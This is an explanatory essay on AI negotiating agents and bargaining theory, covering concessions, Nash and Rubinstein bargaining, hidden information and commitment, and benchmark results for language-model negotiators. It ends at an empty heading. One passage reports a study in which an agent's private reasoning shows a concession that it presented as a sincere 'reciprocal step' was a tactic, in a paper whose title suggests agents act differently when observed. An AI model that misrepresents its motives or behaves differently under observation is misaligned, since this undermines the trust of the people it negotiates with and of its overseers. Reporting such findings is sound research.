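# Do capable AI agents concede and compromise when they negotiate?

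## What counts as a concession

Negotiation is the search for an agreement that every party prefers to having none. People negotiate over house prices, wages, ceasefires and chores, and they have recently begun to delegate some of this work to AI agents. These are programs that use a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) to read the other side's messages and make, accept or refuse offers on somebody's behalf. Walmart uses such agents, supplied by the company Pactum, for small purchasing contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026). If a supplier also uses an agent, the two agents negotiate with each other.

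"Giving ground" can mean several quite different things, and whether an agent that is very good at getting what it wants would ever do it depends partly on which meaning we use. A small sale can illustrate the differences.

### A bicycle for $100 to $200

A woman wants to sell a used bicycle. A dealer has promised her $100 for it at any time, so she will take no less than $100 from anyone else. The buyer can get an equally good bicycle from a shop for $200, so he will pay no more than $200. Neither knows the other's limit. They exchange these offers:

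| Move | Price | Seller's gain at that price | Buyer's gain at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller asks | $190 | $90 | $10 |
| Buyer offers | $110 | $10 | $90 |
| Seller asks | $175 | $75 | $25 |
| Buyer offers | $140 | $40 | $60 |
| Seller asks, buyer accepts | $160 | $60 | $40 |

A party's *outside option* is the best it can get if the negotiation fails. Hers is the dealer's $100, and his is the shop's bicycle. Negotiation textbooks call this the BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". The outside option determines the *reservation price*, the worst terms a party would accept rather than walk away, which is $100 for her and $200 for him. The *bargaining range* (the textbooks' ZOPA, or "zone of possible agreement") contains every agreement that both sides prefer to walking away. Here it runs from $100 to $200. If the shop sold its bicycle for $80, there would be no range,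 and both would do best to walk away.

The *surplus* is what an agreement is worth to both sides together, beyond what they would have without it. At a price *p*, the seller gains *p* − 100 and the buyer gains 200 − *p*. These gains add up to $100 at any price, so in this sale the price determines only how the surplus is divided. At $160, the seller's *share* is 60 percent and the buyer's is 40 percent.

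The same arithmetic works for agreements with many terms. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) use it in *PieArena*, a set of tests they built from business-school negotiation cases. They write *u* for what an agreement is worth to a party and *b* for what that party's outside option is worth. The party's gain is *u* − *b*, and its share is that gain divided by the sum of both parties' gains. Measuring from the outside option matters because a different outside option changes the share even when the price stays the same. If the dealer had promised $130 instead of $100, a sale at $160 would give the seller a gain of $30 and the buyer $40, and the seller's share would be 43 percent instead of 60.

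### Concession, compromise, trade, capitulation

A *concession* is a negotiator's move from their last position to terms that are worse for them and better for the other side. The seller makes one when she lowers her price from $190 to $175. The buyer makes one when he raises his offer from $110 to $140, and another when he accepts $160. The economist Thomas Schelling treated this last kind as central to bargaining. He wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that a bargain comes about when somebody makes a "final, sufficient concession".

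Researchers can measure how fast a party concedes. *Deal Me Maybe* (2026), for instance, uses the average fall in the seller's price per round, which is $15 for the bicycle seller. Researchers can also sort every move by its effect on both sides. *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026), an experiment with people and a robot, uses six classes: concessions, selfish moves (better for the mover, worse for the other side), nice moves (better for the other side, the same for the mover), fortunate moves (better for both), unfortunate moves (worse for both) and silent moves (no change for either). When price is the only issue, any gain for one side is a loss for the other, so only concessions, selfish moves and silent moves are possible.

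A *compromise* is an agreement in which each side gets less than it first demanded. The sale at $160 is one, since the seller opened at $190 and the buyer at $110. A compromise need not be fair. If the seller had opened at $300 and sold at $199, that would also be a compromise, even though she would have taken 99 percent of the surplus. Language models sometimes open with extreme demands. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), where models bargain over chips or points in a game, Meta's Llama Scout began by asking for five blue chips and offering nothing in return. In the same paper, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 followed the more familiar pattern, first demanding 18 points and then moving in small steps to terms of 10 and 13.

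A *trade* needs at least two issues. Each side yields on what it values less and gains on what it values more. Suppose delivering the bicycle would cost the seller $5 and be worth $30 to the buyer. She agrees to deliver it, and he agrees to pay $175 instead of $160. Her gain rises from $60 to $70 and his from $40 to $55. Both have given something up, but both are better off because the surplus has grown from $100 to $125. Political scientists call this logrolling, and Froman and Cohen (1970) compared its efficiency with that of compromise in *Research reports. Compromise and logroll*.

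A party that concedes what the other side wants is trading only if it also gains something it wants. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had language models bargain over the sale of a car with ten terms, including price, delivery date and warranty. The researchers checked whether each new offer moved toward what the model believed the other side wanted and whether it also won something on the model's own priorities. The models (Qwen3-235B, with a repeat on DeepSeek-R1, both from 2025) often worked out what the other side valued and offered it, but they did not reliably gain enough on their own priorities in return.

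*Capitulation* means accepting terms that are worse than walking away. The seller capitulates if she accepts $90 from the buyer when the dealer would still have paid her $100. A concession only has to be worse for her than her own previous offer, so she could make twenty concessions, end at $101 and never capitulate. She could also capitulate without haggling, by accepting an opening offer of $90.

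### Holding out, bluffing, exploiting

*Holding out* is refusing to move in the hope that the other side moves first, as when the seller repeats $175 and waits. A *bluff* is a false statement or signal about one's limits, alternatives or intentions, made to win better terms. The seller bluffs if she says somebody else has offered $180 when nobody has. *Exploitation* is taking more because the other side errs or yields too easily. The buyer exploits the seller if he notices that she drops her price whenever he goes quiet, and so keeps going quiet. A buyer who pays little because he has a cheaper bicycle waiting elsewhere is not exploiting anyone, since his position is stronger.

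Bluffing also differs from *commitment*, which means binding oneself to an action in advance. Schelling imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but says he will pay no more than $16,000. Nothing holds him to that limit until he makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. His claim is now true, and if the seller can see the bet, the seller can only accept $16,000 or give up the sale.

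### What a strong optimizer is

A *strong optimizer* is an agent that reliably picks the strategy with the highest expected payoff by its own goals, whatever those goals are. "Expected" means that the agent weighs each possible result by its probability. For a negotiator who gains nothing when talks fail, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERMS-Bench*, write this as a product:

expected payoff = probability of a deal × average gain when there is a deal

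Asking for more raises the seller's gain if the buyer accepts, but usually lowers the probability that he will. Suppose she has asked for $175, he has offered $140, and her next offer is her last. If he refuses it, she goes to the dealer and gains nothing. She thinks there is a 60 percent chance he would accept $175 and a 90 percent chance he would accept $160. Holding out is then worth 0.6 × $75 = $45 and conceding is worth 0.9 × $60 = $54, so she should concede out of self-interest alone. But if she thinks there is an 80 percent chance he would accept $175, holding out is worth $60, and she should not concede.

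So each side's best move depends on what the other will do. Schelling describes the resulting circle, in which each party concedes only because it thinks the other will not, and what the other does depends in turn on what it expects. Game theorists try to resolve this circularity by looking for an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no party gains by changing its own strategy alone. For some bargaining games, they can calculate each side's share in equilibrium.

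A strong optimizer gets the best result its position allows, which may be the smaller share. Schelling even doubts that intelligence or skill is generally an advantage in bargaining, because a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as someone who really is.

A strong optimizer need not be selfish. The definition concerns how well an agent pursues its goals, whatever they are. If the buyer is the seller's nephew and she wants him to have the bicycle cheaply, dropping to $110 at once may be her best move. An agent may therefore concede because it cares about the other side or because conceding serves its own interest, and its offers can look the same in either case.

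An exchange in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) shows how much a tactical concession can look like a sincere one. Two agents negotiated over how much of $100 one would hand to the other. After the side demanding the money came down from $85 to $75, the paying agent raised its offer from $5 to $10 and called this "a meaningful reciprocal step". In its private reasoning, which the researchers could read, the agent gave its objective as the lowest possible transfer and noted that the user had told it to concede gradually and to use reciprocity as a tactic. The extra $5 was a concession by any definition, but as far as the reasoning shows, the agent offered it to draw a larger one from the other side.

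Only concessions that an agent makes for its own benefit test the theory. We would expect an agent that cares about its counterpart to yield sometimes. The harder task is to show that yielding also benefits an agent with no such concern.

### Why the agreement rate is not enough

We can work out mathematically when an optimizer should concede, but we need experiments to learn what existing models do. The answers may well differ, because existing models are not reliably strong optimizers when they negotiate. Zhang and colleagues ran 13 models, most of them leading systems of spring 2026, through 1,800 price negotiations each against a simulated opponent. Because the researchers had written the opponent's rules, they could calculate a near-ideal strategy. The best model earned 77 percent of what that strategy would have earned. Some of the shortfall came from unnecessary concessions. All 13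 models took less of the surplus when the opponent's messages gave honest hints of its attitude than when they did not, and the researchers report that warm messages led models to give away too much. Such a concession is a mistake, because the agent neither aims to help the other side nor serves its own interest.

Many tests of negotiating agents report how often the agents reach a deal, and the figure is usually high. It is a poor guide to whether they concede or compromise, most obviously because a sale at $101 and a sale at $199 both count as one agreement. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, among the models that closed at least 97 percent of the possible deals, the average share of the surplus ranged from 52 percent (ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro) to 69 percent (Claude Opus 4.6). They also tested a fixed rule that moved 30 percent of the remaining distance to its own limit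 with every offer. A bicycle seller with a $100 minimum who followed it would go from $190 to $163 to about $144. The rule closed 99.9 percent of possible deals, as many as any model, and took 39 percent of the surplus. When Zhu and colleagues set models against one another, GPT-5 and the older GPT-4.1 both closed about 96 percent of their negotiations, but their average shares were 58 and 48 percent.

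A high agreement rate can also hide capitulation. Liang and Xu found agreement in 98.9 percent of 9,840 supply-contract negotiations, yet the weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2 percent of cases. Zhu and colleagues tested for the same weakness with a property sale in which no deal was possible. The buyer had to be free to redevelop the site, and the seller would sell only if it stayed residential permanently. They ran each of 232 models through the sale six times in *self-play*, meaning that the same model played both sides. Only 149 models walked away every time. The 232 models were a very mixed group, and stronger models seem to do better. Zhang and colleagues gave each of 13 models 600 episodes in which no deal was possible. Twelve of the models never closed a deal beyond their own limit, and the other did so once.

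A lower agreement rate doesn't always mean worse bargaining, either. The bicycle seller who expects an 80 percent chance of getting $175 does better by holding out than by conceding to $160, although she will lose the sale more often. Looking only at the share per completed deal is also misleading, because an agent could get one excellent deal, fail to reach agreement in all its other negotiations and still score well. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), in which agents run a simulated online business and haggle with suppliers, found a milder version of this. The agents that got the most out of each deal were also the ones that occasionally held out until the talks collapsed. To judge whether an agent conceded wisely, one needs the agreement rate, the share per completed deal, the sequence of offers and the limits on each side. Experimenters set those limits in a laboratory, but outsiders don't know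 them in most real negotiations.

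## Two bargainers who know everything about each other

Suppose two people, A and B, can have $100 if they agree how to divide it and get nothing if they don't. Both are rational, and each knows how much the other wants the money and how long the other can wait. Neither can fool the other with a bluff or hope that the other will make a mistake. If either concedes, it must be out of self-interest.

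For years economists doubted that these facts were enough to determine who gets what. They tended to attribute the outcome to a vague "bargaining ability", according to the survey *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989). The theorists Zeuthen, Nash and Rubinstein found ways to explain the outcome without it.

### Zeuthen's rule

The Danish economist Zeuthen (1930), in *Problems of Monopoly and Economic Warfare*, compared how much risk of a breakdown each side can stand. Suppose A demands $80 and B demands $70. B's demand leaves $30 for A, so she can have $30 for certain by giving in. If she holds out, she gets $80 if B gives in and nothing if the talks collapse. When the probability of collapse is *p*, holding out is better for her as long as

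(1 − *p*) × 80 > 30, which means *p* < (80 − 30)/80 = 0.625

This highest tolerable probability is her *risk limit*. B can have $20 for certain and is holding out for $70, so his limit is (70 − 20)/70 = 0.714. B has less to lose from a collapse, relative to what he is asking for, so he keeps his demand and A concedes.

In the usual version of the rule, she concedes just enough to make B's risk limit the lower one, and then it is his turn. If they move in steps of $5, the talks go like this:

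| A demands | B demands | A's risk limit | B's risk limit | Product of gains, A's terms | Product of gains, B's terms | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | $70 | 0.625 | 0.714 | 1,600 | 2,100 | A drops to $65 |
| $65 | $70 | 0.538 | 0.500 | 2,275 | 2,100 | B drops to $60 |
| $65 | $60 | 0.385 | 0.417 | 2,275 | 2,400 | A drops to $55 |
| $55 | $60 | 0.273 | 0.250 | 2,475 | 2,400 | B drops to $50 |
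| $55 | $50 | 0.091 | 0.100 | 2,475 | 2,500 | A drops to $50 |
| $50 | $50 | 0 | 0 | 2,500 | 2,500 | Agreement |

The product columns multiply what A would get by what B would get. A's opening terms, for example, give 80 × 20 = 1,600. In every row the side whose terms have the smaller product concedes, and a little algebra shows why. Write *x*A and *x*B for what the two would get on A's terms, and *y*A and *y*B for what they would get on B's. A concedes when her risk limit is lower:

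(*x*A − *y*A)/*x*A < (*y*B − *x*B)/*y*B

This simplifies to *x*A × *x*B < *y*A × *y*B. So each concession replaces the terms that have the smaller product with terms that have a larger one, and the demands meet where the product is largest.

The rule is simple enough to program, and Endriss's lecture slides *Bilateral Negotiation* (2006) present it as a strategy for software agents. But the rule does not establish that conceding is in anyone's interest. Lecture notes from the University of Freiburg work through a case in which one agent follows the rule and the other never moves. The first agent concedes once, then waits for the other to concede, and the talks end in conflict.

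The same difficulty appears if we treat a single round as a game in which A and B decide simultaneously whether to hold or concede. Binmore and colleagues note that this game has three equilibria. In one A concedes, in another B does, and in the third both choose at random. With demands of $80 and $70, A holds with probability 0.714 and B with probability 0.625 in the third equilibrium, so about 45 percent of the time both hold and get nothing. The economist John Harsanyi had to add further principles of rationality to single out the equilibrium that fits Zeuthen's rule.

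Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, derives an even split from a similar idea without a rule about taking turns. In his model, each side chooses how tough to be, which affects both how they divide the money and how likely the talks are to break down. The side with the bigger share loses more from a breakdown, so it has less reason to be tough.

### Nash's solution

The mathematician John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, arrived at the largest product without describing any offers at all. He asked what conditions a reasonable outcome should satisfy. He measured each side's gain in *utility*, a number for how much a person wants something, scaled so that a half chance of a prize has half the prize's utility. Getting no agreement counts as zero. Courses such as Osborne (2018), in *Lecture 9*, list four conditions, or axioms:

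- *Efficiency*: no other possible agreement is better for both sides.
- *Symmetry*: if the situation is the same for both sides, they gain equally. Nash took this to express equal bargaining skill.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: if some agreements become impossible but the chosen one does not, it remains the choice.
- *Scale invariance*: the units in which we measure each person's utility make no difference. Nash built this into his definition of utility.

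Only one outcome satisfies all four, the agreement that maximizes the product of the two gains. We can choose units so that this agreement gives each side a gain of exactly 1. No possible agreement can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, the parties could use a lottery to mix it with the first agreement and get a product above 1, but 1 is the maximum. All possible agreements therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical set in which gains never add up to more than 2. In that set, efficiency and symmetry require a gain of 1 each. By independence, the answer stays the same when we remove the agreements that were not actually possible.

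Nash's example is a barter between Bill and Jack, who have no money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. In the solution, Bill trades everything except his box for everything except Jack's hat. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. Bill gives up the ball although it is worth 2 to him and only 1 to Jack. If he kept it, the gains would be 14 and 4, and the product would fall to 56.

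When both sides value each extra dollar equally, the solution gives A and B equal profits of $50. But a bargainer who fears ending up with nothing can get much less. Suppose A's utility is the square root of the dollars she gets, so she would be as happy with a sure $25 as with an even chance of $100. The product √*x* × (100 − *x*) is largest when *x*, her share, is about $33. B gets the other $67 because he is less afraid of a breakdown, not because he is cleverer.

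Harsanyi (1956) showed in *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games* that Zeuthen's rule leads to the same outcome. Bishop (1964) explains in *A Zeuthen-Hicks Theory of Bargaining* that Harsanyi first had to restate Zeuthen's theory in modern utility terms.

### Taking turns with no deadline

Neither theory shows that each move is the best one for a self-interested bargainer. Nash's axioms describe only the result, and Zeuthen simply assigns the next concession to one side. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein derived a division from the moves themselves. A proposes a split, and B accepts or refuses. If B refuses, B makes a proposal in the next round, and they keep taking turns with no limit on the number of rounds. The only pressure to agree is that a payoff loses value with delay. A payoff that arrives one round later keeps only a fraction of its value,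 called the *discount factor*, written *d*1 for A and *d*2 for B. A more patient bargainer has a discount factor nearer to 1.

With a deadline, the split would depend heavily on who makes the last offer. Osborne (2018), in *Lecture 8*, starts with the ultimatum game, in which A makes a single offer and a purely self-interested B would accept anything. He then adds a second round, in which B makes the offer and would take the whole $100. If B's discount factor is 0.9, that $100 is worth $90 to him at the start, so A has to offer him $90 and keeps $10. With a third round, in which A makes the last offer, she would keep $91.

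Without a last round, each side should offer the other exactly what the other could get by refusing. Any more would be a gift, and any less would bring a refusal. Let *x* be A's share of the money when she proposes and *y* her share when B proposes. Two conditions must hold:

- A is indifferent between accepting B's offer and waiting to make her own: *y* = *d*1 × *x*
- B is indifferent between accepting A's offer and waiting to make his own: 1 − *x* = *d*2 × (1 − *y*)

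Putting the first into the second gives 1 − *x* = *d*2 × (1 − *d*1 × *x*), and so

*x* = (1 − *d*2) / (1 − *d*1 × *d*2)

If both discount factors are 0.9, A's share is 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. She offers B $47.37 and keeps $52.63. B could refuse and get $52.63 a round later, but that is worth 0.9 × $52.63 = $47.37 now, so he may as well accept. If A offered less, B would refuse and then offer her $47.37. After the delay, this would be worth only $42.63 to her, $10 less than she could have kept in the first round.

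If B's discount factor is instead 0.5, A's share becomes 0.5/0.55, or about 91 percent. B is as rational and well informed as before, but each round of delay halves the value of whatever he wins, and A knows that. If B made the first proposal, A would still get about 82 percent.

B might threaten to refuse anything under $70. If A believed him, her best offer would be $70, and the two strategies would be in equilibrium in the ordinary sense. But if A offered $60 anyway, B would do worse by refusing than by accepting, so A has no reason to believe the threat. Game theorists exclude such empty threats by requiring a *subgame-perfect* equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is its best one at every point the talks could reach, even those they never do.

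Rubinstein's game has only one such equilibrium. Binmore and colleagues give a short proof that they credit to Avner Shaked and John Sutton, which is easiest to follow when both discount factors equal *d*. Let *M* be the largest share a proposer could get in any subgame-perfect equilibrium, and *m* the smallest. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer and gets at most *M*, which is worth *dM* now. He will accept anything above *dM*, so *m* is at least 1 − *dM*. He can also guarantee himself *dm* by refusing, so *M* is at most 1 − *dm*. Both inequalities can hold only if *m* and *M* equal 1/(1 + *d*), which is the formula above with equal discount factors.

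A's advantage from going first shrinks as the rounds get shorter. If B's money loses value twice as fast as A's and the gap between offers is tiny, A gets two-thirds whoever starts. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, showed that the outcome approaches Nash's solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible, whether that pressure comes from impatience or from a small chance that any refusal will end the talks. The utilities in Nash's product reflect attitudes to delay in the first case and attitudes to risk in the second.

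### What a better alternative changes

In Rubinstein's game, a better outside option often doesn't bring a better deal. Suppose A and B are equally patient, make offers in quick succession and would split the $100 evenly. If somebody promises B $30 to leave, he gains nothing by threatening to go, because A knows he prefers $50. If the promise is $60, A has to match it and keeps only $40. Economists call this the outside option principle.

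The result changes if the talks may end by chance rather than by B's choice. A and B then each get what a breakdown would leave them, plus half of whatever remains. A $30 fallback now helps B, because any refusal might end the talks and leave him with it.

| B's fallback (A has none) | B's share if he decides whether to leave | B's share if chance may end the talks |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $50 | $50 |
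| $30 | $50 | $65 |
| $60 | $60 | $80 |

The bicycle sale shows how much this distinction can matter. If the dealer's $100 and the shop's $200 bicycle are what happens when talks break down, the price is $150, and it would rise to $165 if the dealer promised $130 instead. But suppose the parties turn to the dealer and the shop only if they choose to, the bicycle is useless to the seller while she waits, and having one is worth $240 to the buyer. Two equally patient parties would then split the $240 evenly, for a price of $120. The dealer's $100 would not affect that price, and a promise of $130 would raise it to $130.

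In *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989), the prediction that an outside option matters only if the bargainer would otherwise leave did well against the older practice of adding it to the bargainer's share of the surplus. But this outside option principle depends on details of the model. In the standard model, a party can leave only after refusing an offer. Binmore and colleagues describe a variant, which Shaked had in mind for fast deals over the telephone, where a party can also leave after the other side refuses its offer. It can then present any offer as final, and there are equilibria in which the other side believes this and equilibria in which it doesn't. *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* (2026) shows that when a seller can switch between buyers, the principle holds only with further restrictions on the equilibria.

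### A large share given up without a concession

With equal discount factors of 0.9, a strong optimizer in A's position opens by offering the other side $47 of the $100. A gets everything she first demanded, so she has made no concession and the deal isn't a compromise. A researcher who counted concessions would record none and might call A inflexible, although she has no better offer to make. If she opened at $90 and came down in steps, she would only lose money to the delay. When two parties haggle, either someone is making a mistake or the situation differs from Rubinstein's.

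How much the optimizer yields depends on its patience, its alternatives and the order of moves. Nash assumed that both bargainers were equally skilled. In Rubinstein's game, once both sides are fully rational, neither can win a better share by being cleverer. Patience here depends on the client's circumstances more than on the bargainer's temperament. A program never tires of haggling, but if its client needs a bicycle by Monday, that deadline determines the discount factor, which is the model's measure of patience.

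Some language models can already solve problems of this general kind when all the values are given. In *Information Bargaining*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used language models to calculate equilibria. Two of the models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, passed the researchers' checks on tasks with known theoretical answers. Later sections discuss whether models actually play the equilibrium when they haggle, as well as agents built directly on Rubinstein's formula.

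### How much depends on the assumptions

The exact shares are sensitive to the rules of the negotiation. In the earlier examples, A's share was $10, $91 or $53 depending on whether the talks could last two rounds, three or forever. If only one side may make offers, that side has all the bargaining power.

The form of the waiting cost also matters. Suppose each round of delay costs A a flat $1 and B a flat $2, instead of a percentage. A then gets the entire $100. If we swap the costs, A gets $1 even though she goes first. With equal flat costs, there are many equilibria. When the costs are at most a third of the total, the parties in some of these equilibria refuse offers before agreeing, so even rational parties who know everything may waste time. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, found that there can also be several equilibria when the parties' actions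 during a disagreement affect their payoffs in the meantime.

Rubinstein also assumed that neither party can bind itself to a demand. If A could make an enforceable bet like that of Schelling's house buyer, A could hold out for $80 however patient B was. Binmore and colleagues share Schelling's doubt that people can often make such commitments, but agree that commitments matter enormously when they are possible.

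Rubinstein's formula also fails to settle the division when units of money are too coarse. Suppose A and B are dividing a dollar in whole cents and both discount factors are above 0.99. Any division is then possible in equilibrium. A party who expects 70 cents next round can reasonably refuse 69 cents now, because at a discount factor of 0.991 the 70 cents are worth about 69.4 today. Holding out is credible because the smallest possible concession costs more than a round of waiting. Binmore and colleagues think this seldom matters in practice, because money usually comes in fine enough units. But it could matter for two programs that exchange offers every few seconds. At an interest rate of 10 percent a year, $100 takes almost nine hours to lose one cent of value, so if interest is the only cost of delay, the formula doesn't settle how the programs will divide the money.

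Adding a third party has a similar effect. Shaked constructed a game in which three players take turns proposing a division and all must agree. When the discount factor is at least one-half, any division can be an equilibrium. If a player proposes more for itself than expected, the others then expect one of the players it shortchanged to receive everything in the next round, which gives that player good reason to refuse. Requiring every player to ignore the history of the talks restores a single equilibrium. With discount factors of 0.9, the shares would then be about 37, 33 and 30 percent, in the order the players propose. But Osborne doubts that this is clearly the right equilibrium to select.

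The assumption least likely to hold in an actual negotiation is that each side knows the other's values and patience, knows that the other knows its own, and so on without end. Suppose both discount factors are 0.9, but A mistakenly believes that B's is 0.5. She offers him $9.09, expecting him to accept, and he refuses. By the time he makes a counteroffer, the money is worth a tenth less to both of them. Unlike a bargainer who knows everything about the other side, she also can't tell whether he refused because he is patient, since an impatient man who wanted a better offer might have refused too.

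## Bargainers who hide their limits or pretend to be stubborn

Rational bargainers who know everything about each other have little reason to haggle. When they have something to hide, they may exaggerate, stall or walk away from deals both would have liked, even if neither makes a mistake.

### A sale by sealed offers

In *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983) studied a simple sale with hidden limits. The buyer and the seller each submit one sealed offer. If the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the price halfway between the two. If not, there is no sale.

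Suppose the bicycle seller's and buyer's reservation prices are each equally likely to be anything from $100 to $200, and each person knows only their own. If both submitted their true limits, every worthwhile sale would go through. But a seller with a minimum of $120 who expects an honest buyer does best to ask for about $147. She loses some sales but gets a better price in the others. The buyer has the same reason to offer less than his limit.

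Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, give the equilibrium in which the parties gain the most on average. If we rescale the limits to run from 0 to 1, a seller with minimum *s* asks for 2*s*/3 + 1/4, and a buyer with maximum *b* offers 2*b*/3 + 1/12. In dollars, the buyer's offers are then spread evenly from $108.33 to $175. Suppose the seller with the $120 minimum raises her asking price *a* by one dollar. If the buyer's offer is higher still, the price rises by 50 cents. If his offer falls within that one dollar, she loses the sale and with it a gain of *a* − 120. The two effects balance when

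*a* − 120 = ½ × (175 − *a*)

This gives $138.33, the same as the formula.

The buyer's offer reaches the seller's only if *b* − *s* is at least 1/4, or $25 in the bicycle sale. A buyer with a maximum of $180 offers $161.67, and the two trade at $150. A buyer with a maximum of $140 offers $135 and there is no sale, although a price of $130 would have left both sides $10 better off. About 44 percent of the worthwhile sales fail this way, but they are the least valuable ones, so the parties still realize 84 percent of the possible gain.

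A seller is bluffing if she says that $138.33 is the least she can accept when she would take less. If she only asks for $138.33, she is shading her offer, which is not quite a bluff because she hasn't said what her limit is.

After the parties open the offers, each can work out the other's limit, and they may find that they missed a good deal. The equilibrium holds only if they still walk away from that deal. If they expected to talk again, they would have reason to choose different offers from the start.

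### No procedure catches every good deal

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mediator or set of rules can prevent all of the lost sales if both sides join voluntarily and no outsider subsidizes them. Their theorem applies when each side knows only its own value and a worthwhile deal is possible but not certain. Under these conditions, no procedure can get self-interested parties to trade in every case where they should and in no others. The result also covers long negotiations, because delay reduces the value of a deal.

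In the bicycle sale, a mediator could ask both sides for their limits and order a sale whenever the buyer's is higher. If he charges the buyer the seller's stated minimum and pays the seller the buyer's stated maximum, honesty is the best policy for both, because neither can improve their own price by lying. However, if the seller's minimum is $120 and the buyer's maximum is $180, the buyer pays $120, the seller receives $180, and the mediator is $60 short. He could try to recover the money with an entry fee, but a seller with a minimum of $200 expects to gain nothing and would refuse to pay. He can't exempt her, because he can't tell her from other sellers. The same goes for a buyer with a maximum of $100. Ausubel and colleagues show that any other procedure that achieves every worthwhile sale must give the parties the same expected gains, apart from fixed fees, so it has the same deficit.

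For evenly spread limits, no procedure can achieve more than 84 percent of the possible gain. A fixed price of $150 that each side could only accept or refuse would remove the reason to exaggerate, but it would achieve only 75 percent. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that a fixed price can achieve at least half of the possible gain when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

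The theorem holds only under certain conditions. If the seller's highest possible limit is below the buyer's lowest, everyone knows that a deal is worthwhile, and any price in between will do. Efficient trade may also be possible when only impatience is hidden, or when the two sides' values are correlated. With *m* buyers and *m* sellers, competition shrinks the inefficiency roughly in proportion to 1/*m*². Joint ownership can remove the problem altogether. Two partners with evenly spread private values can always arrange for the one who values the business more to buy out the other, provided that neither owns more than 78.9 percent. Neither knows whether they will end up buying or selling, so exaggerating in either direction is risky.

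The problem is worse when the seller knows something that affects the buyer's value. Suppose a used car is worth between $0 and $10,000 to its owner, only the owner knows how much, and it is worth half as much again to the buyer. A sale could always benefit both. But at a price of $6,000, only owners who value their cars below $6,000 will sell. Those cars are worth $3,000 on average to their owners and $4,500 to the buyer, who would therefore lose $1,500 on average. The buyer would lose on average at any other price too, so no procedure produces any trade.

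In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had five leading language models bargain with hidden reservation prices. Even the strongest model missed some worthwhile deals. The paper cites the theorem as context, which implies that two perfect optimizers would miss some too.

### A seller who cannot stop lowering her price

In ordinary haggling, a buyer who values the bicycle highly loses more by waiting, so one who keeps refusing probably values it less. The seller then wants to lower her price, and a clever buyer can exploit this by refusing even when he values it highly.

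Suppose everyone knows that the seller's minimum is $100. There is a 70 percent chance that the buyer would pay up to $200 and a 30 percent chance that he would pay no more than $140, but only he knows his limit. The seller makes all the offers. If she could bind herself to one price, she would ask for $200 and expect a gain of 0.7 × $100 = $70. But once the buyer has refused $200, she is tempted to try $140, and a buyer who would pay $200 can anticipate this.

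With a discount factor of 0.9 for both buyer and seller, the formulas in Ausubel and colleagues give prices of $151.40, then $146, then $140. The $200 buyer is indifferent between them, because the $54 or $60 he could gain by waiting is worth the same at the start as the $48.60 he gains by accepting at once. The seller expects about $43.70. If she makes offers about ten times as often, so that the discount factor is 0.99, she opens at $141.19 and expects only $40.40, compared with the $40 she would get by asking for $140 immediately.

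This is an instance of the Coase conjecture. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1972 that a monopolist selling a durable good would lose its market power if it could change its price often enough. Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson later proved a version for bargaining. If the seller is sure that a trade would benefit both sides, then as the time between offers shrinks, her opening price falls toward the lowest value the buyer might place on the good, and the talks end almost at once. She concedes nearly everything in doubt, even when the buyer probably values the good highly.

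The result assumes that both sides are about equally patient. If only the buyer becomes extremely patient, the seller loses all her bargaining power, while a more patient seller facing the same buyer gains some. There is some evidence that patience helps in real haggling. Backus and colleagues (2020), whose work Bergemann and colleagues summarize, examined over 25 million eBay negotiations. Sellers lowered their offers and buyers raised theirs as talks went on, and more patient buyers paid less.

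A program that can send a new price every second is close to Coase's case. If the program were the seller, its speed would be a handicap unless its owner could make it stick to a price. In the example, the ability to make it stick is worth about $30.

### Binding oneself

Schelling built his account of bargaining on the idea that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". An apparent weakness may therefore help a bargainer more than wealth, which doesn't necessarily help at all. Union leaders who want $2 an hour and expect an offer of $1.60 may persuade their members that anything much below $2 would be a failure. They then can't accept $1.60 without risking their positions, and the management knows it. A government can bind its negotiators by law and let the other side see that the legislature won't meet in time to change the law. A buyer can send an agent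 who has no authority to pay more than a certain price. A software agent could do the same job if the seller can inspect its instructions and be sure that nobody will alter them.

Such a commitment is useless if the other side doesn't know about it, and it may have loopholes. In Schelling's house example, the seller could offer a small sum to the person who took the buyer's $5,000 bet in return for cancelling it. The seller could threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise, in which case that person would collect nothing.

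Schelling also imagined a society in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If both sides know each other's limits, the first to make an offer with these words wins, because the other can only take it or leave it. If they bargain by letter and a commitment binds the writer on signing, both may sign before either letter arrives. They are then stuck with incompatible demands and no sale. The advantage may go to someone known to be unable to receive messages, since the other side can't deter him by committing first.

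### Two commitments at once

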